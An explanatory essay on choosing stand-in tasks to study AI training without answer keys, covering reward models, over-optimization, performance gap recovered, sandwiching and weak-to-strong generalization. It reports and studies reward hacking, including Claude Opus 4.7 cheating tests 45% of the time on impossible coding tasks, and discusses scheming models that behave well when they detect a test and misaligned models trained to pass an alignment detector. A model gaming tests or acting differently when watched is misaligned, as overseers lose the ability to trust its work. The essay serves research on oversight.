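# Choosing proxy domains to study training where correctness cannot be checked

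## What it means to train a model when answers cannot be checked

A proxy domain is a stand-in task on which researchers test a training method for AI systems, because they can measure the results better there than on the task they care about, called the target task. The target task is typically something like giving sound advice or weighing conflicting evidence, for which nobody has an answer key. This makes it hard to train a model on the task and just as hard to find out whether the training succeeded. Both difficulties stem from how developers now train language models.

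A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of documents. At this stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages that follow, gives the example of a Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the law on internet gambling. The later stages, known together as post-training, turn the model into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a scorer gives it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the source of the scores.

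### Training against an answer key

The simplest scorer is a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open language model, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An answer that passes a deterministic check earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns zero.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large training run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 complete attempts. In mathematics it had to put its final result in a box, where a program could find it and compare it with the known answer. In programming, the code had to pass a set of prepared test cases. The algorithm then gave each attempt an "advantage", its reward relative to the rest of the group:

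advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct attempts more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them, although nobody has graded the reasoning. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition during the run.

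The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make tasks such as mathematics and code easy to train on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. A yes-or-no check can't rank solutions this way, but averaging over many problems makes up for that. Mathematics and code have these properties partly because people prepared the checks in advance. A competition problem is easy to mark once its author has written down the answer, and a program is quick to mark once an engineer has written tests that cover the ways it might fail.

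Even so, automatic checks are less reliable than the word "verifiable" suggests. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of automatic mathematics checkers, found one that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance for error grew with the size of the number. Checkers also reject correct answers, sometimes only because the model wrote them in an unexpected format. In programming, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that passing every public test is necessary but not sufficient for a solution to be correct. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward need only be reliable enough that optimizing it improves the real task. DeepSeek's answer-matching met that standard, but no such program exists for much of what people ask of an assistant.

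### Substitutes for the check

The older substitute is human comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. People cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers in people's place. In the usual formulation it gives each answer a number *r*, and the difference between two numbers sets the predicted odds:

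probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model *r* gives two answers the same score, it predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If answer A scores 2 points higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Developers then run reinforcement learning against *r* much as they would against an answer key.

Often a language model also replaces people in comparing answers. To train its reward model for general helpfulness, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had an earlier language model choose between them. The model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear margin and made sure that the winning answers were about as long as the losing ones. The random order and similar lengths guard against known weaknesses of language models as graders, which tend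 to favour an answer for its position or length.

A developer can also skip the separate reward model and ask a language model to judge each response directly. The judge may return a plain yes or no, but *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues that a single verdict discards too much information when a request has many parts, since a response that meets most of them gets the same "no" as one that meets none. It instead uses a rubric, which is a list of small criteria drawn from the prompt. The judge rules on each criterion several times, and the response earns partial credit. Some rubrics also specify how much weight each quality deserves, which matters for work such as a short story, where a checklist alone is of limited use. Another variant has the judge look for specific errors instead of certifying that an answer is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* takes this approach because finding one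 mistake is easier than confirming that the whole answer is correct.

Each of these methods uses a judgment in place of the missing answer, and that judgment depends on the comparer's preferences, the judge model's training or the rubric writer's choices. How much harm this does depends on the task.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output. Recognizing whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy task because nobody can write down the rule, even though almost anyone can do it.

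The bus example shows that a fuzzy task need not be hard to supervise, because people judge photographs well even though their rules for doing so are poor. A task is hard to supervise when human judgment of the output is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with questions such as how much evidence an experiment provides about whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. They cite a precedent from physics, where nineteenth-century researchers widely accepted, without evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether.

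Averaging the scores of more judges brings the result closer to the truth when their errors are random, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out. It does not remove a systematic error that the judges share, and their agreement makes that error look better established. A model trained on their approval learns to produce the kind of error they do not notice.

Researchers use the labels inconsistently. Bowkis and colleagues class writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, because they think people can give a reliable training signal for it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses "fuzzy" for any task that is hard to verify easily and objectively, and describes writing short stories as highly subjective and hard to verify. These descriptions can both be true if readers can tell good stories from bad ones but cannot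 show that their judgments are right.

### Why a task resists checking

Even a question with a definite answer can be impractical to check, sometimes because checking takes too much work. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, although it's clear how to do it. Ye and Benton work on a version of this problem in which a few experts could grade the model's output well, but the model produces far more than they could ever read. The remedy is to get more out of each expert judgment.

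Another obstacle is time. *Asymmetry of verification* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a moment, but learning whether it benefits people in general would take years. That is too slow for a training run that needs thousands of scores a day, and spending more money does little to speed it up.

Questions of taste may never have a common answer. Two readers can disagree about a poem without either being wrong, and a tone that suits one user of an assistant may not suit another. In these cases each person's reaction is itself the evidence, so averaging reactions can erase the differences between people that a developer wants to measure.

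The remaining obstacle is the judge's competence. A layperson comparing two legal arguments may confidently choose the more fluent one, even if its reasoning is weaker. Experts can help avoid this mistake, but not when no available human can evaluate the output. That problem has motivated proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

Real tasks often combine these obstacles. Good advice on whether to change careers depends partly on the person's values, its results take years to appear, and a stranger grading the transcript may know little about the field. A method that lowers labeling costs by making better use of a few good labels does not help on a task where the labels are wrong.

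### How optimizing a score can lower quality

An imperfect score can work well for comparing a few answers and still fail as a training target. For example, a reward model may learn that people like thorough answers and, as a result, slightly overrate length. Early in training, the model being trained becomes more thorough, and the score and the real quality rise together. Later, real improvements become harder to find, but padding is still easy and still raises the score. The score then keeps rising while quality levels off and eventually drops, which is called over-optimization.

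When DeepSeek trained a model against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. The company therefore confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, and it avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. In an early demonstration from 2022, which Lambert reproduces, Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Lambert considers such over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned approximation.

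This is harder with automatic checks, but still possible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, according to company figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite.

The usual defence against over-optimization is a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the model it started as. This slows over-optimization but also slows learning. Another defence is to stop training before the model gets worse. Ye and Benton trained a small model against its own unaided grading and used a much stronger model in place of a human expert to judge the results. By the stronger model's standards, the small model improved at first and then got worse within a few hundred steps. The turning point varied considerably between runs, so they could not fix a safe stopping point in advance and had to keep getting fresh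 scores from the stronger model. On a real target task with no trustworthy scorer, the same decline could go unseen because the only available score would still be rising.

### Measuring how much a method achieves

Where a trustworthy score does exist, researchers often summarize a method's success as the performance gap recovered (PGR). Ye and Benton take the measure from earlier work by Burns and colleagues on weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a stronger model on a weaker one's labels. It relates the method's result to a weak baseline and to the best attainable performance, the ceiling:

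PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

With a baseline of 60, a ceiling of 80 and a method that reaches 70, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the method has closed half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the method matched the baseline, and a negative value means it did worse.

The ratio makes it easy to compare results across tasks, but equal ratios can represent different gains. In Ye and Benton's experiments, training directly on the stronger model's scores raised performance by 39 points on short stories and by 18 points on plans for research experiments, so a PGR of 0.5 represents about 20 points in the first case and 9 in the second. The ceiling also depends on the experimenters' choices. Ye and Benton manually stopped their ceiling runs when the model's outputs began to lose variety. If the true ceiling in the small example had been 90 instead of 80, the same method would have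 scored 0.33. Measurement error also matters more when the gap is narrow, because an error of two points shifts PGR by 0.1 when the gap is 20 points wide and by 0.5 when it is 4.

All three numbers in the formula must come from a trusted score, and a target task without an answer key has no such score. The central difficulty in the field is that researchers can invent and apply a method for training good judgment but cannot test it on the task it is meant for. They therefore choose a proxy domain where a trusted score or label, called the reference judgment, does exist. They withhold the reference judgment from the training method and use it only at the end to measure how well the method worked. In one common arrangement, called sandwiching, experts hold the reference judgment and non-experts try to match it with AI help.

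Researchers must then infer whether what they find in the proxy domain also holds in the target domain. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem for developers who train a model on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. In their example, the target task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the easier task is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks are similar, and a model that learned the easier one might well come to understand what drives honest behaviour. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty reliably, a model could become excellent at predicting their results without getting any better at detecting dishonesty, and its scores on the easier task would look the same in either case.

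## What makes a stand-in task informative

In their honesty example, Bowkis and colleagues call designing a new experiment the true task and predicting the results of existing tests the training proxy. In a footnote, they split the hope that success on the proxy will lead to success on the true task into three claims. Performance on the proxy must reliably indicate performance on the true task. It must still do so in deployment, where the model meets situations that training did not cover. Performance on both tasks must also persist from training to deployment.

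The claims about deployment are less worrying, because developers can narrow the gap between training and deployment by continuing to train on data from real use. It is harder to establish whether skill at predicting test results makes a model better at designing tests, because somebody has to score the designs. Developers turned to a proxy because nobody could score them reliably.

Other sciences have the same difficulty. Toxicologists feed a chemical to rats because they cannot ethically feed it to people, but to know that rats are a good guide, they seem to need the facts about people that they lack. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this the extrapolator's circle. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott explains that researchers have little reason to apply a claim to the target until they have tested it there, and by then they no longer need the stand-in.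 Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, adds that researchers can usually learn something from the target directly, but tend to prefer a stand-in because it is cheaper, easier to control or less ethically fraught. This eases the problem a little, since partial information about the target can still count for or against a stand-in.

Bowkis and colleagues see two long-term ways to validate a training proxy. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict what a model will carry over from one task to another, or they could find a better way to evaluate the true task, perhaps through debate, and use it to check the proxy. Developers can't yet rely on either. For current experiments, Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that are hard to supervise but have known answers, and they name two sources of such tasks.

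One source of stand-in tasks is work that a domain expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot, as in sandwiching. The non-expert stands in for people supervising a model that knows more than they do, so the supervision contains real human mistakes. This approach does not cover questions whose answers experts cannot judge either, which are the ones that concern Bowkis and colleagues most.

Completed research can supply stand-in tasks when its results appeared after the model's training data ends. At the time, it may have been hard for anyone to judge which hypothesis was right, but later work settled the question. Few such results exist for a new model, so one proposal is to use weaker models with earlier cutoffs, which have seen less of the later research. Another is to train models on different proxies and compare how well they then do on completed research problems. This would measure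 transfer directly, though only to a substitute for the true task.

In most experiments on training methods, the result that has to carry over from the stand-in task to the target task is which method works best, not the skill the model learned. For example, a researcher who tries four methods on short stories hopes that the best one will also work best on career advice, but does not expect a model trained on stories to give good career advice.

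### From the measured score to the target

How informative a proxy domain is depends on two links. The measurement link connects the score researchers record with real quality inside the proxy domain. The transfer link connects quality in the proxy domain with quality on the target task. If the target task is career advice, school mathematics has a strong measurement link, because a program can mark the answers, but its transfer link is probably weak. Asking a few strangers to rate career advice stays close to the target, but their ratings may not measure its quality well.

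A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the links combine. Suppose that the measured score, the quality in the proxy domain and the quality on the target all vary across training methods according to normal distributions. Suppose also that the errors in the two links are independent, so that whatever distorts the measurement has nothing to do with whatever separates the proxy from the target. The correlation between the score and target quality is then the product of the two links:

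r = measurement correlation × transfer correlation

If a researcher picks two methods at random, the one with the higher score is also better on the target with this probability:

chance of picking the better method = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With r at 0 the choice is a coin flip, and with r at 1 it is always right.

| Illustrative proxy domain | Measurement | Transfer | r | Chance of picking the better method |
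|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well measured but distant | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Noisy but close | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 65% |
| Noisy but close, averaging four independent scores | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 74% |

The close but noisy domain comes out slightly ahead, and it also has more room to improve. Perfect measurement would raise the distant domain's correlation only to 0.40, which gives a 63% chance of picking the better method, because its weakness lies in transfer. Averaging four scores for each method raises that chance to 74% in the close domain, provided that the judges do not share errors. By the same formula, a researcher would need an r of about 0.95 to pick the better method nine times in ten, which is well above what usually counts as a strong correlation.

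Researchers who select data for training language models can measure this chance directly, because their target is expensive to score but can be scored. They train small models on different data recipes, rank the recipes, and check the ranking against larger models. *DataDecide* (2025) calls the rate of correct choices decision accuracy. On two programming benchmarks, small models were too weak for their share of correct answers to distinguish the recipes. When the researchers instead measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, decision accuracy rose from a trivial level to 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. A better measurement can therefore sometimes make a seemingly useless stand-in informative.

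Drug trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that patients care about, such as avoiding a heart attack. Statisticians distinguish the association between surrogate and outcome across patients from the association across trials. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains that patients with milder symptoms may also have better final outcomes, yet a treatment that relieves the symptoms may leave the outcomes unchanged. Only a comparison of several trials can show whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

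*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines for planning trials, contrasts how two trials justified their surrogate endpoints. One trial chose pulse wave velocity, the speed at which the pulse travels along the arteries, and cited its correlation with heart disease and death. Another chose systolic blood pressure and cited a meta-analysis showing that treatments' effects on blood pressure correlated with their effects on cardiovascular events and deaths. The guidelines rate the blood pressure evidence more highly.

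The correlations in the illustration are the stronger kind of evidence because they are measured across training methods. Evidence that a model judge agrees with experts about individual answers is more like the pulse wave evidence. It is useful, but it does not establish that when the judge rates one training method's answers above another's, experts will too.

### How optimization breaks the links

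The multiplication above also assumes that errors stay independent while methods optimize the score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, explains why they may not. The paper calls a stand-in reward correlated if it rises and falls with the true reward under a base policy, the behaviour before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for the stand-in gets less true reward than the base policy.

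Their traffic example shows how this can happen to a sensible measure. Under typical human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a controller optimized for average speed left commuters worse off than human drivers did. A controller can raise the average speed of moving cars, for instance, by holding others back at a junction. Human drivers seldom do this, so the original data contain almost no cases in which average speed rises without commutes getting shorter, but optimizing for speed steers the controller toward those cases.

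The transfer link can fail in a similar way. Before any special training, a model that writes good stories may also give good advice, because both depend on a general command of language. Training on stories can then improve skills that only stories need, such as suspense or vivid description, so the stories get better without any improvement in the advice. The two abilities were correlated because of the general command of language, which this training did not improve.

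Optimization also makes comparisons between methods unfair. Suppose a cautious method reaches a true quality of 70 and the score overrates it by 1 point, while an aggressive method reaches 65 but exploits enough weaknesses in the score to gain 10 points. The worse method wins, 75 to 71. Running the experiment again would produce the same winner, because the error comes from the method and not from random noise.

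The usual penalty on drifting from the starting behaviour also helps, because it keeps the system where the correlation still holds. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recounts a proof by Laidlaw and colleagues that a suitably penalized objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens, so a poor proxy allows only small changes in behaviour. The proof assumes that the correlation is positive to begin with, which researchers cannot check on a target task that has no trusted score.

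### Six criteria for a proxy domain

These problems suggest six criteria for judging a candidate domain.

**A withheld reference judgment.** The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates why it matters to keep the reference judgment out of training. In its example, a developer has many ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one that wants what its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, so out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass. If the developer uses the test only after training, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the models to pass, and misaligned models need only a small change to do so, nearly all of them pass and the chance falls to about 10%. The essay acknowledges that this last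 figure is a guess about how training behaves, while the 50% follows from the arithmetic.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on a test early enough may also increase the share of aligned models, so a developer should weigh that benefit against the damage to the test. It also argues that repeated attempts are probably not independent, since the same community produces all the ideas. If several fail, the rest probably deserve less confidence. These are good reasons for a developer who needs one well-behaved model to consider training on the test. They matter little in a proxy domain, where researchers need the reference judgment for measurement, and the reply agrees that training on a test makes it a worse measurement.

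**Ordinary supervision should err in the proxy domain as it would on the target.** If people judging the target would reliably accept confident nonsense, the supervisors in the proxy domain should accept it too. Corrupting a fifth of the correct labels at random would not reproduce this, because a training method can average out random mistakes. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, suggests a more realistic way to limit supervision, using tasks in which the judge does not see everything that an AI agent does. Missing information then stands in for the limits of human understanding. The match is imperfect, since a person who sees every step and misunderstands it may feel more confident than one who knows that some steps are missing. The question of whether the errors are of the right kind also applies to experiments that hide known answers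 from the supervisor.

A stand-in task is informative only if the difference between a weak method and the best attainable one is large compared with the noise in its scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested this with models trained on 25 data recipes. It compared the spread of scores across small models with the fluctuation in each model's score over its last five saved versions. The ratio of spread to fluctuation correlated strongly with decision accuracy (R = 0.791), but neither measure did so by itself.

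The useful range also shifts as models improve. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, found that a given benchmark helps with decisions only at certain levels of scale and capability, and its team removed some noisy benchmarks from their average. Experimental settings can add another error that repeated scoring will not reveal. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and Lyu, 2025) showed that slightly different training settings could reverse which data appeared better. Using identical settings for every data recipe favours whichever recipe they happen to suit. Training the small models with a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, gave much more reliable results across 23 recipes. Researchers who compare training methods in a proxy domain should expect the same problem if they tune one method carefully and leave another at its defaults.

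**Resistance to shortcuts.** A model should not be able to score highly without the ability the domain is meant to test. In completed research problems, the obvious shortcut is memory, so the results must be newer than the training data. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a less obvious leak, in which an AI agent builds a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and saves it under a filename that reveals its purpose. A model that notices the name can behave well during the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

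**A stand-in task is more informative if its scores do not simply follow general capability.** If every new model improves on a benchmark regardless of how it was supervised, a rising score is weak evidence of better supervision. AISI therefore asks for a benchmark of reward models for research advice, with evidence that its scores are uncorrelated with general progress from verifiable rewards and more computing power. It also asks for realistic datasets on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse.

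This requirement is severe if taken literally. Good research advice takes knowledge and reasoning, so more capable models ought to give somewhat better advice, and a benchmark that detected no improvement might be measuring noise. A more practical version is to compare methods on the same starting model and ask whether they differ by more than extra capability would explain. Datasets on which larger models do worse are also valuable, because they isolate problems that progress elsewhere will not fix.

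Results from a stand-in task should predict which methods work in other domains. Medicine's standard for surrogate endpoints would require testing several methods in both the stand-in domain and another domain. This is possible only where both domains have a reference judgment. The target domain has none, so researchers must infer whether the results transfer to it. Testing in a series of domains that come gradually closer to the target would make that inference a smaller extrapolation.

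A note for AISI's alignment team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes such a chain for an AI meant to make money. Developers could first reward it for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real account, and finally for raising the value of a company. Each stage gives more direct feedback than the last but carries more risk. According to the note, alignment probably has no comparable stages, because the most direct test of a very powerful AI would be to release it and see whether disaster follows. For more ordinary targets, such as advice, developers can often observe some outcomes safely, though late. Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to such targets is disputed.

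### Testing on proxies that training never used

No single domain is likely to meet all six criteria, so researchers could use many. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical framework. The standard defence against memorization in machine learning is to train on some examples and test on others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to hold out entire proxies as well.

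In one framework, a proxy has three parts: a loss, which measures how badly the model does, a collection of situations, and a threshold for acceptable loss. Self-driving cars illustrate the need for the threshold. A developer who trains a car to imitate human drivers may prefer model A to model B because A predicts the exact path better on wide, empty roads. If A is also more likely to hit an obstacle, the average loss barely changes, because obstacles are rare. With separate proxies for ordinary roads and for hazards, A has to meet both thresholds. Once A meets the threshold for ordinary roads, further gains there cannot make up for a failure on hazards.

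The developer imagines a large population of such requirements, trains on some and tests on others drawn at random. A model that has only learned the quirks of its training requirements should do worse on the new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the difference between the model's violations on the whole population and on the training set the mis-alignment gap. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements, because a model that violates every requirement has no gap either.

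They also work out how much testing this takes. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the developer wants to catch any model that misses more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1. By their formula, 60 fresh requirements with 35 examples each are enough, because a model that bad would pass all 60 at most 5% of the time. Estimating the size of the gap takes far more testing. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 fresh requirements to get within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A more sophisticated method needs fewer examples, but they prove that in the worst case the number of fresh requirements must quadruple each time the permitted error is halved.

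Work on fuzzy tasks uses only a handful of proxy domains, far fewer than 60. Even if a method succeeded in six domains drawn at random from all the relevant ones, and each success were measured perfectly, the results would rule out only failure rates above about 39% with 95% confidence. In practice, researchers choose domains with convenient data, and the ones they leave out are likely to be those where measurement is hardest.

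The guarantees also apply only to the population the developer has written down. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that a thousand near-duplicate proxies may leave an important requirement uncovered. They suggest that an AI agent could write the proxies, but the agent may share blind spots with the model it tests. The guarantees hold for a model fixed before the test, so developers who use the results to choose between models need fresh proxies to evaluate the one they choose. Their framework leaves open how many proxies a model must train on before it does well on unseen ones.

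The extrapolator's circle remains because a target without a trusted score cannot be among the held-out proxies. Using a broad range of proxies still gives some protection against a bad choice. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, a talk on a related proposal, observes that one detailed simulation of the world offers no guarantee if its designers got the world wrong, but a broad range of simulations may still expose a problem. The same reasoning favours three rather different proxy domains over three versions of one.

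### Choosing by structure instead of subject

A stand-in task may be more informative if it shares what makes the target domain hard to check, even if its subject is different. For medical advice, one such task has a judge assess claims about a document that only the AI has read. Like a patient, the judge depends on a better-informed adviser and cannot easily check what it says. Medical exam questions are a more obvious choice because they share the subject, but they come with an answer key and contain the relevant facts, and nobody bears the consequences of a wrong answer.

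*Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, recommends studying habits that current models acquired in their ordinary training and that resemble scheming in structure, even if they look nothing like it. The aim is to learn whether training could remove scheming from a model that had developed it. Researchers have tried to find out by deliberately building models with hidden bad behaviour, but that behaviour has sometimes been very easy to detect or remove. This may mean that real scheming would be too, or only that the artificial version was shallow.

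One proposed project uses reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended work. Researchers would collect some examples of a model doing this, train it to stop using those examples, and then test it on other opportunities to cheat. By varying the number of examples, they could learn whether the model loses the general habit or only avoids the cases it was trained on. They would also train away some harmless habits to see whether reward hacking is unusually hard to remove. A developer who had caught a model scheming a few times would face much the same situation.

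Researchers may disagree about which similarities between a stand-in and its target matter. For example, reward hacking usually lacks the long-term concealment that makes scheming dangerous, and researchers may differ on whether this makes it a poor stand-in for scheming or is only a detail. Reiss traces the same problem through the literature on animal experiments. Requiring an animal model to resemble its target in all relevant respects would rule out nearly every experiment. It is workable to require similarity only in the respects known to be relevant, but this standard is only as good as current knowledge. In medicine, arguments from similarity carry little weight on their own. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted ranking of evidence for surrogate endpoints that puts biological plausibility at the bottom,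 below associations across patients and well below the measured effects of treatments.

Judging how closely a stand-in resembles the target task is also a fuzzy task, and perhaps a hard one to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues give nearly this example, asking how relevant an experiment on a specially built model is to whether a future model is scheming. If people misjudge relevance in a consistent direction, everyone in a research programme may agree on the wrong stand-ins.

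Steel's answer is to compare the stages of a process instead of the whole. Trott recounts Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Epidemiologists had linked them to cancer in people, but no one could run the decisive experiment. So researchers compared how rats, mice and humans break them down. The early stage was similar in all three. At a later stage, mice neutralized the poison very effectively, but rats and humans did not. The researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide without tracing the entire process in people.

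Reiss objects that the method requires more knowledge of mechanisms than researchers usually have, especially about social systems. Knowledge of human judgment and language models is similarly limited. Still, researchers can check some stages of the mechanism in the target domain without an answer key. For example, they can test whether people judging career advice are swayed by a confident tone by showing them the same advice in a hesitant and a confident version. If the ratings differ, tone is distorting them, whichever advice is right. Evidence, not just plausibility, then supports using a proxy domain whose supervisors make the same error, at least for studying that error.

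## Experiments that hide known answers from the supervisor

Researchers can obtain a reference judgment by choosing a task that already has an answer key and hiding the key until the end. A mathematics problem can then stand in for a question that nobody can grade, as long as researchers train the model with the kind of flawed supervision they would have on the target task.

Researchers also use the hidden answers to calculate performance gap recovered (PGR). The baseline is the supervisor's accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a model trained on the hidden answers.

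### People who know less than the model

The design came from a problem with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) observed that GPT-3 had learned from a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, and could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But when someone asked about an illness, the model tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. A person who knew less medicine than the model had no obvious way to get its best advice, or to tell whether they had got it.

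Cotra proposed to study this by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one better than the model at some fuzzy task and one worse. For example, software engineers would first train a model to write short functions. People who cannot code would then try to train a model to the same standard, perhaps with other models explaining the code to them. In another version, people who speak only English would train a model to translate into French, using only a dictionary. Cotra left out games such as Go, where a program can determine who won without anyone judging the moves.

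*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a protocol. Non-experts, who may not consult experts or anything experts have written, work on the model until they are convinced it does the task well. Experts then evaluate the result. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, because no expert will be there to correct them on the real target.

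Their own trial was simpler. Participants could chat with a model that often made mistakes, but they could not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exams. The other group answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words and had only five minutes per question, which made competent readers into non-experts.

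| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four assisted people, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for expert performance | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. Measured by PGR, individuals with the model's help closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and estimated expert performance on exam questions, and 63% on timed reading.

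The participants' weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because the model made it sound plausible and they knew too little to object. This overconfidence matters more for oversight than average accuracy does, because no one would recheck an answer that the whole group was sure of.

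Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that their trial also departed from the protocol. They showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they would learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This gave participants feedback they would not have on a real target, although their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants in each group for doing too well alone, with scores of 84% and 89%. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but removing the strongest ones makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless. It also requires experts who know more than the model, so suitable tasks become scarcer as models improve.

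### A weaker model in place of the people

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the non-experts with a small language model. This made experiments fast and removed the need for a model whose ability falls between that of two groups of people. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, many of them incorrectly. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels.

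A student model can do better than its teacher because it may already have learned the subject. If a strong student model can already distinguish valid inferences from invalid ones, the labels only have to indicate that the researchers want it to report validity. Random mistakes in the labels do little harm, but if the mistakes follow an easily learned pattern, the student can learn that pattern along with the task.

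Burns and colleagues tried this on three kinds of data. On 22 datasets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. They then added a training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the weakest teachers but could exceed 40% when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student.

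The third dataset contained the human preferences that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Here the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to copy the teacher's errors. Combining the extra training with stopping at peak accuracy raised recovery to 30–40% of the gap. But finding the peak required the correct answers, so Burns and colleagues describe this step as cheating.

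Of the three datasets, the preference data is the closest to a task without an answer key, and it gave the weakest result. It is also the least trustworthy reference, because the raters may have made some wrong choices. A student that recovered the whole gap would predict the raters' choices, including the wrong ones, as well as a model trained directly on them.

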